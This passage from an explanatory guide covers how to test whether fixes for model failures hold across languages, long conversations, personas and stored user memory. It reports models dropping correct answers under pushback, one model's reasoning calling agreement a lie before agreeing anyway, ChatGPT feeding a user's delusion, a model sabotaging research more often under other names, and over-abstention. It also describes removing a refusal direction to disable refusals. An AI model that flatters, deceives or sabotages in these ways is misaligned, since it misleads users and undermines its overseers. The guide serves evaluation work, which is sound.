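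*Stick to What You Know* (2026) found more encouraging results when it studied fine-tuning on data matched to what a model already knows. It tested the models on questions with false premises, questions about invented concepts, and ordinary questions with a noun replaced by something that doesn't exist. One version of the method declined to answer a much larger share of the unanswerable questions in all three groups. That version also declined most often on the study's other factual tests, so some of the gain may be general caution.

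*DeclineCraft* (2026) measured this problem on a new benchmark, using models that other researchers had already trained to abstain. The models abstained often on the new questions but were poor at judging when they should. One with 3 billion weights abstained on 89.3% of the questions it should have declined, up from 35.7% before the training. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. A version with 7 billion weights showed the same pattern.

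A third model, *Abstain-R1* (2026), did better. It correctly abstained 87.7% of the time and still attempted 73.1% of the answerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its abstention rate and attempted slightly more, but Abstain-R1's result is respectable for a model with 3 billion weights. Its developers left out collections made up mostly of vague or badly underspecified questions because these didn't fit their definition of unanswerable. Such questions would make a good held-out test, especially since post-training didn't help with missing context in AbstentionBench.

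A developer can build the same kind of test on purpose by leaving one type of unanswerable question out of the training data, then testing the model on that type. The developer can then repeat the process with a different type left out. Each test should include similar questions that do have answers.

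## Testing other languages

The quiz tutor's developers promised that their fix would work in Spanish as well as English. They can check by translating the test prompts and counting failures again. A high count could mean that the fix doesn't carry over to Spanish, but the tutor may also understand Spanish poorly, or there may be errors in the translation or the grading.

*LSR* (2026) cites an earlier study in which training on human feedback cut harmful replies by about 45% in high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, but by only 20% in low-resource ones. Newer experiments also show gaps, though their size depends heavily on the model and the language.

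### Refusal training in one language

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran the most direct test, reported in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started with two Llama models that other developers had altered to stop refusing requests, then retrained copies to refuse harmful requests in one or more languages. They tested each copy on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful reply. The lower-resource figures are averages for Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

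| Training data | 70B model, English | 70B model, lower-resource | 8B model, English | 8B model, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 81.1% | 68.7% | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| English only (2,889 examples) | 0.05% | 9.1% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Six high-resource languages (17,334) | 0.4% | 5.2% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| All 12 languages (34,668) | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 6.0% |

English-only training removed most of the larger model's failures in every language, but the model still failed on 9.1% of requests in the lower-resource languages and on nearly 20% in Slovenian. Training on all 12 languages almost closed the gap. That dataset was 12 times as large, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra examples. Both models had also learned to refuse before, and the retraining may have partly restored that behavior. A fix for something a model has never learned might transfer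 less well to other languages.

For the smaller model, English-only training seems to have worked better than training on all 12 languages. But it cut the share of replies in the user's own language by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English is safe but serves a Czech speaker badly, and a count of harmful replies doesn't measure this.

Transfer also varies between model families. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports results for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B after safety training in high-resource languages alone. On one multilingual test, Gemma-2-9B gave harmful replies to 1.16% of requests and Qwen3-8B to 5.88%. On another test, Qwen3-8B's rate was 23.39%.

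### The shared refusal direction

These gaps seem to conflict with a finding from May 2025. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that models refuse in much the same way internally whatever the language. They translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages and recorded the models' activity as they read them. For each language they studied as a source, they computed

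$$r = \operatorname{mean}\, h(\text{harmful}) - \operatorname{mean}\, h(\text{harmless})$$

where $h$ is the activity at a chosen layer and position in the prompt. The result, $r$, is called the refusal direction. They computed it from 128 requests of each kind and tested it on 572 harmful requests per language.

The English refusal direction also affected refusals in other languages, which suggests that the model doesn't have a separate refusal mechanism for each language. Adding the direction to the model's activity brought harmful replies close to zero in most languages, and removing it stopped most refusals. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai had similar effects, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

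Yet without any such edits, the Llama model in the study answered 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. The languages could still share a mechanism if harmful requests activate it less reliably in some of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model separates harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yoruba scored higher than German on their measure of separation (0.32 against 0.22), but the model answered only 3.5% of harmful requests in German.

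Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, offer a better explanation. They tested three models in 23 languages and found that the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but 43.9% in low-resource ones. They then scored each request by how far the model's activity extended along a direction computed from ten high-resource languages. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, including some languages where the model rarely refused.

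But harmful requests scored lower overall in low-resource languages. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model refuses when the score is above 5. In English, harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 2. In another language, they score about 4 and 1. The scores still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model refuses neither because both are below 5.

Adding more of the direction restored many of the missing refusals, as this explanation predicts, although some requests still got an answer. Aziz and colleagues also used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to help a classifier decide when to strengthen the direction and when to remove it. In low-resource languages, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 to 54.5 points.

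Languages don't all share this mechanism equally, though. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested one Qwen model in three more languages. Adding the English direction cut harmful replies from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. A direction computed from Bashkir had almost no effect on refusals in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also finds only a weak connection between requests in low-resource languages and the English representation of harm, but its evidence is correlational.

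So an English fix can work in other languages through the shared direction, but a developer can't assume the signal is strong enough in each of them.

### Sycophancy and hallucination

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the largest multilingual study of sycophancy, also reports a gap between languages. It tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion weights on 188,100 items each, spread across 38 languages. Each test checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to a prewritten sycophantic reply or to one that declined or disagreed. Models preferred the sycophantic reply 20% to 37% of the time in high-resource languages and 35% to 57% of the time in five languages almost absent from their training, such as Khmer and Lao.

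Shah and colleagues chose this method so that clumsy writing wouldn't affect the results, but poor comprehension still can. A model that understood neither reply might choose the sycophantic one about half the time, and several of these models came close to that rate. Some of the increase may therefore come from guessing rather than a stronger tendency to agree. But guessing can't explain why some models preferred the sycophantic reply more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics in these languages, unless something else about the wording made that reply more probable.

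Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, separate the two causes by first asking each question without pressure. They gave three models 100 questions from each of two collections, in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, then pushed back on the answers without suggesting another. On questions about common misconceptions, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights dropped 64% of its correct answers in English but only 10% in Japanese. A fix developed on the English prompts would have started from the language with the largest drop. GPT-5.4 mini was steadier, dropping between 16% and 26%.

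A Llama model changed its answer in 65% of trials on the same collection. Nearly two-thirds of these changes were from a wrong answer, and 40% to 45% of those led to the right one. Counting every change as sycophancy would greatly overstate the problem.

Pokharel and Agrawal also compared prompts that might fix the problem. Telling the model to put accuracy before agreement reduced dropped answers by 14 to 16 points in GPT-5.4 mini but hardly helped Llama. Telling the model to translate the question into English and reason in English reduced them by 16 to 34 points across all three models. To check whether GPT-5.4 mini just understood the questions better in English, they tested it with the translation prompt but without pressure. Its accuracy barely changed on the misconceptions (77.0% to 76.2%), so better comprehension doesn't explain the gain on those questions. Its accuracy rose from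 79.5% to 87.8% on the other collection, so comprehension may have helped there.

Translated prompts may also understate sycophancy. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) found more sycophancy in Hindi than in English in four models. In the one model tested with literal translations, the rate was close to the English rate and rose only when the prompts were adapted to Indian culture, though the estimate is imprecise. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found Claude warmest and most affirming in Hindi, followed by Arabic, and more likely to question assumptions in English and Russian. Warmth isn't the same as sycophancy, but this variation across languages is a good reason to test feedback on people's work in more than one.

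For hallucination, the size of the gap between languages depends on what researchers count. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic, and found more hallucination in the lower-resource languages. The smallest model's rate peaked in Icelandic, where up to 60% of answers contained at least one hallucination. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) covered 30 languages and six families of open models. Models hallucinated more in high-resource languages because they wrote longer answers, but the rate for a given length showed no clear relation to how much text a language has online. Neither study tested a fix, so it's still unclear how well abstention training in English transfers to other languages.

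### Finding the cause of a gap

Testing before the fix gives the developer a baseline. If Spanish failures were 40% before the fix and stay at 40% after it, while English failures fall sharply, the fix probably didn't transfer. If Spanish failures fall as much as English ones but started higher, something other than a failure to transfer is keeping them high.

Comprehension questions can show whether the language itself is the problem. The developer asks the model to summarize each test prompt in English, without any pressure or request to act on it. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) did this with harmful requests. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters correctly stated the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in four lower-resource languages.

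Poor comprehension can also make a model look safer. The same four models gave harmful replies 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% in the lower-resource languages. But refusals made up 70.1% of their harmless replies in English and between 23.3% and 60.8% in six other languages, where more of the harmless replies were failed attempts. A developer who counts only harmful replies could mistake poor comprehension for a successful fix.

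This problem is shrinking in the strongest models. In October 2025, Anthropic's *multilingual support* page listed Claude models' Yoruba scores at 46.1% to 78.9% of their English scores. In 2026, the listed range was 87.0% to 98.5%. The newer scores use the models' highest effort setting, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is large. Needless refusals can also be rare across languages. *HealMed* (2026) collected 400 replies per language from each model to ordinary medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2% in Zulu and none in English, while GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The large gaps between languages in refusing *harmful* requests come mostly from smaller open models.

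Native speakers need to check both the translations and the grading. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open models in ten languages by government AI institutes. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The Cantonese reviewers were judging replies for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired, so the prompt no longer asked for anything wrong, a problem that checking the wording alone would not have caught.

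The institutes also compared an automatic grader with human reviewers. The grader and the reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, most often because the grader accepted a reply that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. Some replies fit neither label, such as a Telugu reply about a man in Yokohama that switched to English and described where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born.

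Graders therefore need a separate label for unusable replies. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o marked none of a Llama model's English replies as invalid, but 94 of about 315 in Swahili and 139 in Javanese. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 71 in Swahili and 111 in Javanese. The amount of text a grader can read may also matter. *AfriGuard* (2026) measured higher refusal rates in African languages with a new grader than with an older one, perhaps partly because the new grader cut off less of the text. A grader can be accurate in English, or on average across languages, and still make such errors, so the developer should have native speakers grade a sample of replies in each language without knowing which version of the model wrote them.

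### An example with the quiz tutor

Suppose the company wants to offer its tutor in Swahili. The developers have a new fix for "are you sure?" and test it on the same 200 questions in both languages. For simplicity, assume initially wrong answers stay wrong.

| Result on 200 questions | English, before fix | English, after fix | Swahili, before fix | Swahili, after fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the pushback | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
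| Right, then dropped | 95 | 19 | 50 | 10 |
| Right and kept | 95 | 171 | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong at the end | 105 (52.5%) | 29 (14.5%) | 150 (75%) | 110 (55%) |

After the fix, the tutor dropped 10% of its initially correct answers when users pushed back, down from 50%, in both Swahili and English. It still ended up wrong on 110 of the Swahili questions (55%), compared with 14.5% of the English ones, but it had already missed 100 of those 110 before anyone pushed back.

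A native speaker then finds translation errors in 8 of the 100 missed questions. When the developers ask the tutor to restate the other 92 in English, it restates 80 incorrectly. Weak comprehension explains most of the failures, and more training against sycophancy would do little to reduce them. If the tutor had still dropped 45 of its 100 correct answers after the fix, the developers would have had good evidence that the fix didn't transfer.

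The 100 questions that the tutor can answer in Swahili may be the easier ones, so the developers should compare its results on the same questions in English. They should also ask the tutor what the Swahili for "are you sure?" means, because a tutor that doesn't understand the pushback may keep its answer for that reason alone.

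## Testing long conversations

The quiz tutor's developers have so far tested one pushback at a time, but a student who disagrees with the tutor may keep disagreeing. Suppose the repaired tutor drops a correct answer after only 5% of pushbacks. If every pushback carries the same risk $p$, the chance that the tutor has given in at least once after $n$ of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a tutoring model has an independent 5% chance of giving in each time a student pushes back, the chance that it gives in at least once is 5% after one pushback, 23% after five and 64% after 20. A fix that looks nearly perfect when tested with a single pushback could therefore fail most students who push back 20 times.

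The real risk probably changes as the conversation goes on. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. If the tutor has already told the student that B "has some merit", agreeing outright is a smaller step than it was at the start. The student may also bring new arguments or get upset. Training examples tend to be short, so they often cover none of this. Each of the tutor's 2,000 examples was one question and one reply, so none showed the tutor keeping its answer over several turns.

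### Turn of Flip and Number of Flips

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a set of 500 conversations with five user messages each. In 100 of them, the model has to defend an assigned position in a debate while the user repeats that they disagree. The other 400 begin with a question that assumes a stereotype or false claim is true, and the user then defends that assumption in prewritten messages. GPT-4o judges whether each reply keeps to the expected position.

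The benchmark has two measures. Turn of Flip is the number of replies a model gives before it first abandons the expected position, averaged over conversations. Number of Flips is how often it changes sides from one reply to the next. (The paper's formula for Turn of Flip gives the turn of the first failure instead, but some of the reported scores are below 1, so the researchers evidently counted the turns before it.)

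Suppose the correct answer is C and a student argues for B throughout. The table shows four ways the conversation could go.

| Tutor's five replies | Turn of Flip | Number of Flips |
|---|---|---|
| C, C, C, C, C | 5 | 0 |
| C, C, B, B, B | 2 | 1 |
| C, C, B, C, B | 2 | 3 |
| B, B, B, B, B | 0 | 0 |

Turn of Flip is the same for the two middle conversations, although the tutor briefly recovered in one of them. Number of Flips isn't enough on its own either, because a tutor that is wrong from the start never changes sides and so scores zero.

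Hong and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with system prompts. In one, they told the model to reason in the third person, as someone called Andrew. With this prompt, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights held its position in debates for 4.02 turns on average, up from 0.83. But its score on false premises fell from 1.93 to 1.75, so a developer who tested only debates would have missed that the fix was a narrow patch.

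Five turns are too few to test stronger models. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 4.97 out of 5 in the debates, so we can't tell whether it would have given in at turn 6 or never.

### SPINE

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 25 turns and replaced the scripts with a simulated user. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 plays someone who sincerely believes a false claim, such as that stoplights detect cars by their weight. After each reply, the simulated user picks one of 24 tactics and writes a one-sentence challenge, which might cite a trusted source, complain of feeling dismissed, or just disagree. The simulated user must find a new argument every time and may never concede, however good the reply was.

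The test has 100 questions with a false premise and 100 unethical requests, which ask for advice based on a stereotype about a group of people. Claude Sonnet 5 also judges each reply, scoring it from 0 (a collapse) to 4 (a firm correction of the user). A reply counts as a collapse only if the model asserts the false claim or the stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. Apologizing or dropping the subject doesn't count. The conversation ends at the first collapse.

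Tang and colleagues ran the test in July 2026 on four commercial models and three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of items on which each model had collapsed by a given turn. The false-premise figures also count questions that the model got wrong at turn 1, before any pressure.

| Model | False premise: wrong at turn 1 | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Unethical request: by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
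|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 46 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 54 | 62 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 37 | 57 | 70 | 90 | 17 | 27 | 44 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 37 | 57 | 70 | 88 | 25 | 45 | 62 |
| Olmo 3 Base | 52 | 68 | 75 | 77 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

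GPT-5.6 Terra would have had a perfect score on unethical requests if the test had stopped at turn 5. On false premises, it still held its position on 75 questions at turn 5 but later abandoned it on 40 of them. The Olmo results are harder to interpret because those models had only the ten most recent turns in context, and the base version often repeated the same reply, which the judge counted as holding its position.

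These figures can only rise with the number of turns, because a collapse at turn 3 also counts at turn 25. The rise therefore doesn't by itself show that models become more likely to collapse as a conversation goes on. A better check is the risk per turn among the false-premise conversations that haven't yet collapsed. For GPT-5.6 Terra, this was about 6% both in turns 2 to 5 and in turns 6 to 10. Between the same two ranges, it stayed at about 14% for DeepSeek, fell from 12% to 8% for Claude, and rose from 15% to 32% for Gemini. Only Gemini clearly became more likely to collapse. A flat average can hide some increase, though, because the conversations that reach turn 6 without a collapse are presumably those with the questions on which the model was least likely to collapse from the start.

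The right fix depends on why the model fails in long conversations. If it fails mostly because it has many chances to, then making it more reliable on each single pushback will also help in long conversations. If earlier turns make the model more likely to give in, the training has to include long conversations.

The simulated user also has a large effect on the result. By turn 5, DeepSeek had collapsed on 20% of false premises with SYCON Bench's fixed scripts and on 50% with the full SPINE procedure. The figure was 33% when the simulated user could adapt but had only the four strategies from the scripts. It was 46% when the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user with all 24 tactics. By turn 25, the figures were 75% with Haiku and 92% with the full procedure. A developer who changes the simulated user between the tests before and after a fix can't tell whether the fix or the new user caused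 the difference. Even with the same simulated user, the two versions of the model will face different messages, so it makes sense to run each question several times and to keep a fixed script as a second comparison.

The researchers could examine the reasoning of four of the models. They used another model to check whether the correct position still appeared in that reasoning at the moment of collapse. On false premises, it appeared in 83% of collapses for both DeepSeek and Gemini, 65% for Olmo 3 Think and 50% for Claude. On unethical requests, the figures ranged from 65% to 89%. In the stoplight conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply agreed with the user and left out the note.

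The Claude and Gemini traces were only summaries, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer. But Hong and colleagues had found something similar using a different method. When they asked models directly about false premises the models had not challenged, the models identified 51% to 75% of them as false. Lack of knowledge therefore explains only some of these failures, and teaching a model more facts probably wouldn't fix the rest.

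SPINE's strict definition of collapse leaves out many bad replies. GPT-5.6 Terra did not collapse in 35 false-premise conversations, but in 21 of them it gave at least one reply that mostly validated the user and dropped the correction. Gemini advised treating people differently because of their group in 41 of the 100 conversations about stereotypes, and 16 of those did not count as collapses.

The definition of failure also affects which requests look harder to resist. Tang and colleagues found that models resisted better on stereotypes than on facts. They suggest that safety training penalizes endorsing stereotypes, while no training objective teaches a model to hold to a correct fact when a user persists. That's plausible, but GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern in SYCON Bench, lasting 1.23 turns on stereotypes and 2.92 on false premises. SYCON Bench counts ignoring the stereotype as a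 failure, whereas SPINE counts a failure only if the model endorses it.

The model's position weakened after 44% of emotional appeals, the highest rate for any tactic, compared with 22% of plain disagreements. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so the appeals may have come when the model's position was already weakening. Still, an upset student is an obvious case for the tutor's developers to test.

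A person labeled 100 of the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and 88 of the labels matched the verdicts. That is decent agreement, although in one row of the table the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was evaluating its own replies.

### What OpenAI has reported about ChatGPT

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grew, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that went against its safeguards.

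Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that such tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, so they directly test whether a model can recover from earlier concessions. On the mental health portion, the score for GPT-5's chat model rose from 0.251 in August to 0.944 in October, but its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored 0.883.

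One weakness of a fixed transcript is that the user's earlier messages respond to a different model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests with simulated users whose messages depend on what the model has just written. OpenAI grades every reply in these conversations, not just the last one.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains in long single conversations. Safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those involving harm to others. The tests measured how often the model gave the intended safe response in difficult conversations where the danger became clear only gradually, such as when an earlier message changed the meaning of a later request.

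These percentages are improvements, not success rates, and OpenAI didn't publish the rates before and after. The natural reading is that they are relative gains. In that case, a rise from 40% to 60%, which cuts failures by a third, and a rise from 60% to 90%, which cuts them by three quarters, both count as a 50% improvement. OpenAI also built the test cases to be hard, so the figures don't mean that half of all dangerous replies in ChatGPT disappeared.

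According to the same announcement, OpenAI trained the model to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation and added safety summaries, which are short notes that a separate model writes about serious risks in a user's earlier conversations. The training presumably produced the 50% and 16% gains, since the model can already read the earlier messages in a single conversation without a summary. With context carried between conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

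A summary changes what the model reads, so its benefit can disappear if the system writes a bad summary or none at all. OpenAI's summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A developer can measure how much each change contributes by testing the old and new models with and without the summaries. If the new model improves only when it has a summary, the training hasn't fixed much.

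Later results show that gains in long conversations can be lost. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from August, tests several versions of ChatGPT's model with simulated users. The self-harm score rose from 0.839 for GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.852 after an update in May and 0.967 after another in June. It then fell to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of replies that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. A developer relying on the standard self-harm test, which grades only the final reply, would have missed this decline because the last two models scored almost the same on it (0.937 and 0.934).

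If the May update included the training OpenAI announced that month, that training came with a large gain on one set of long conversations but only a tiny gain on another. Scores from different reports aren't comparable, though. GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 0.913 on self-harm in its own system card, and OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change over time.

These scores are shares of replies, but a user experiences a whole conversation. If each conversation had 20 replies, a failure rate of 3.3% per reply could mean that from 3% to 66% of conversations contained a failure, depending on how the failures cluster. A developer should report the share of conversations that contain a failure as well as the share of replies that fail.

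### Are simulated users too persistent?

Few people would argue about stoplights for 25 turns, and a real person who did might eventually accept a good explanation, which SPINE's user can't do. SPINE's collapse rates are therefore poor estimates of how often ordinary users talk a model out of the truth. OpenAI's testing gives this objection some support, since the decline in GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm score didn't show up in tests with real users.

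But tests with real users can easily miss rare failures. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 report that its estimates of how often bad replies occur in sensitive situations have wide error bars, because such replies are rare and its trials with users are small. A trial that finds no increase is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

Rare cases also involve many people at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the share stayed the same, that would be over 1.3 million people a week. Most presumably got acceptable replies, and many conversations were probably short, but even a low failure rate could cause great harm in this group.

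One long conversation shows how bad the harm can be. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyzes more than a million words that a man named Allan Brooks exchanged with ChatGPT. For nearly a month, the chatbot encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. This conversation would barely change an average over all of ChatGPT's conversations.

Brooks's case also points to a gap in SPINE. ChatGPT helped build the delusion, rather than starting out with the truth and being argued out of it. A simulated user who only disagrees would never produce a conversation like that, so developers also need simulated users who agree with the model, get excited and take each idea a little further.

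I think persistent simulated users are worth using as a stress test, as long as nobody reports the resulting failure rate as the rate in ordinary use.

The tutor's developers promised that their fix would work in conversations of up to 30 turns. They can test this with four versions of each conversation, all ending with the question "Are you sure?" about the same correct answer.

| What comes before the final "are you sure?" | What it tests |
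|---|---|
| Only the question and the tutor's answer | The short conversation, for comparison |
| 20 turns on other quiz questions, without any pushback | Length alone |
| Repeated pushback on this answer, which the tutor has resisted | Accumulated pressure |
| The same pushback, with one earlier reply edited so that the tutor partly agrees | An earlier concession |

If the tutor fails more often after 20 friendly turns than in the short conversation, training it to resist arguments may not help, because nobody has argued with it. If it fails mainly after the edited reply, the developers can add training examples in which the tutor corrects its own earlier mistake.

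## Testing personas, user histories and signs of a test

The tutor's input includes more than the student's messages. A system prompt may give the tutor a name and a character, and a memory feature may add notes from the student's earlier sessions. The look of a prompt can also suggest that it comes from a test. Any of these can change while the student's question stays the same, so a fix has to work across them too.

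### The character the model plays

Kutasov and colleagues changed only the name of the AI that Claude Sonnet 4 was playing in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude.

They suspect that the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acts as AIs do in the fiction it has read. If so, the name Claude would link the model to the character that safety training shaped, and another name would weaken that link. They measured the effect of the name, but this explanation is a hypothesis. It fits their finding that stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct. They tested the name swap in only one scenario and on one model.

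Companies that build products on someone else's model usually rename it, so this matters for ordinary fixes as well. The tutor's developers should test with no persona, with the name and character they plan to ship, and with a character likely to bring out the fault, such as a coach who is always encouraging. They should also test without the persona they trained on, since the goblin habit in OpenAI's models spread well beyond the personality in which it was rewarded.

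The name of the *user* seems to matter much less. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, trained a model on conversations that labeled the other speaker "John" instead of "user". The model was about as sycophantic toward names it had never seen in training as toward John. Its sycophancy apparently depended on whether it was addressing someone. Strengthening a feature linked to addressing someone raised the share of correct answers that a Gemma model with 9 billion weights dropped after "Are you sure?" from 75% to 85%. Similar steering had no consistent effect on models that had only learned to predict text.

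### What the model knows about the user

Many chatbots save facts about a user and add them to later prompts. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term memory-induced sycophancy for cases where stored beliefs or traits influence an answer that should not depend on them. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that this can happen even when the user doesn't repeat the belief. Suppose the tutor's notes record that a student is sure heavy objects fall faster. When the student later asks a neutral question about falling objects, the tutor gives an answer that leans toward the old belief. A test that only measures how the tutor responds to pushback would miss this.

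Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured the effect with real histories. For two weeks, 38 US college students asked a chatbot whatever they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

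Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile that a model had condensed from those conversations. The table shows the rate without history and the estimated changes from that rate, in percentage points.

| Model | No history | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
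| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The paper writes these changes with percent signs, which makes "+45%" look like a relative increase. They are coefficients from a linear regression on a yes-or-no outcome, so they are points. Gemini's rate rose from 30% to about 75%, which is two and a half times as high. (Strictly, the coefficient describes students who were neither men nor liberals, but the researchers found no significant differences by gender or politics.)

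A short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. A developer can test this by giving the model the profile without the instruction, and then the instruction with a nearly empty profile.

When the researchers gave the models unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini, so some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. Without this control, they might have attributed all of Gemini's 12-point rise with full conversations to what the students had revealed about themselves.

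The study is small, and its judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the majority of three human annotators only 81.5% of the time. But the differences between models are large enough to take seriously. They also fit OpenAI's statement after the GPT-4o episode, quoted by Willison, that memory had made sycophancy worse "in some cases" but that the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Which facts the model has about the user can also matter. In a second experiment, the students rated explanations of US policies that the model wrote with and without their history. The explanations moved toward a student's politics only when the model had inferred those politics correctly, and the shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A test that uses a bland, invented profile could easily miss this.

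### Advisers and debating partners

Describing the user in a prompt doesn't always make a model more compliant. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models the same prompts with and without a description of an invented user that included age, job and personality. Another model compared each pair of replies, so a result of 50% means the description made no difference.

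When the models gave personal advice, the replies written with a description of the user were more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%. The models used what they knew about the user to question the user's view of the situation. In debates, the description made the models more open to the user's position in 70% of pairs.

Extra text alone didn't cause the increase in openness. In one Qwen model, replacing the description with neutral text left openness at 46% when the user agreed and 50% when the user disagreed. Basic demographic facts alone raised these figures to 74% and 84%.

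Kelley and Riedl conclude that the model's role determines the effect, making it more independent as an adviser and more accommodating as a peer. That's reasonable, but the advice and debate prompts also differed in subject, and the researchers scored them on different measures. A cleaner test would keep the question fixed and change only the role. The tutor's developers could do this by telling the model that it is the student's teacher in one version and a study partner in another.

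They also ran ten-round debates with the Qwen model. A description of the opponent didn't significantly change how often the model abandoned its position. But when the opponent argued from invented personal experience, the odds of the model abandoning its position were about 2.4 times as high as with generic arguments. So a test needs users who talk about their own lives during the conversation, as well as user profiles in the prompt.

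Kelley and Riedl found no effect on whether the models blamed the user in moral judgments, while Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles had a large effect on judgments of posts from the same forum. Unlike Jain and colleagues, Kelley and Riedl didn't tell the models how to use the description. This fits the suspicion that an instruction to personalize causes much of the harm, but the studies also used different models, and only one used real people's histories.

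### The subject of the conversation

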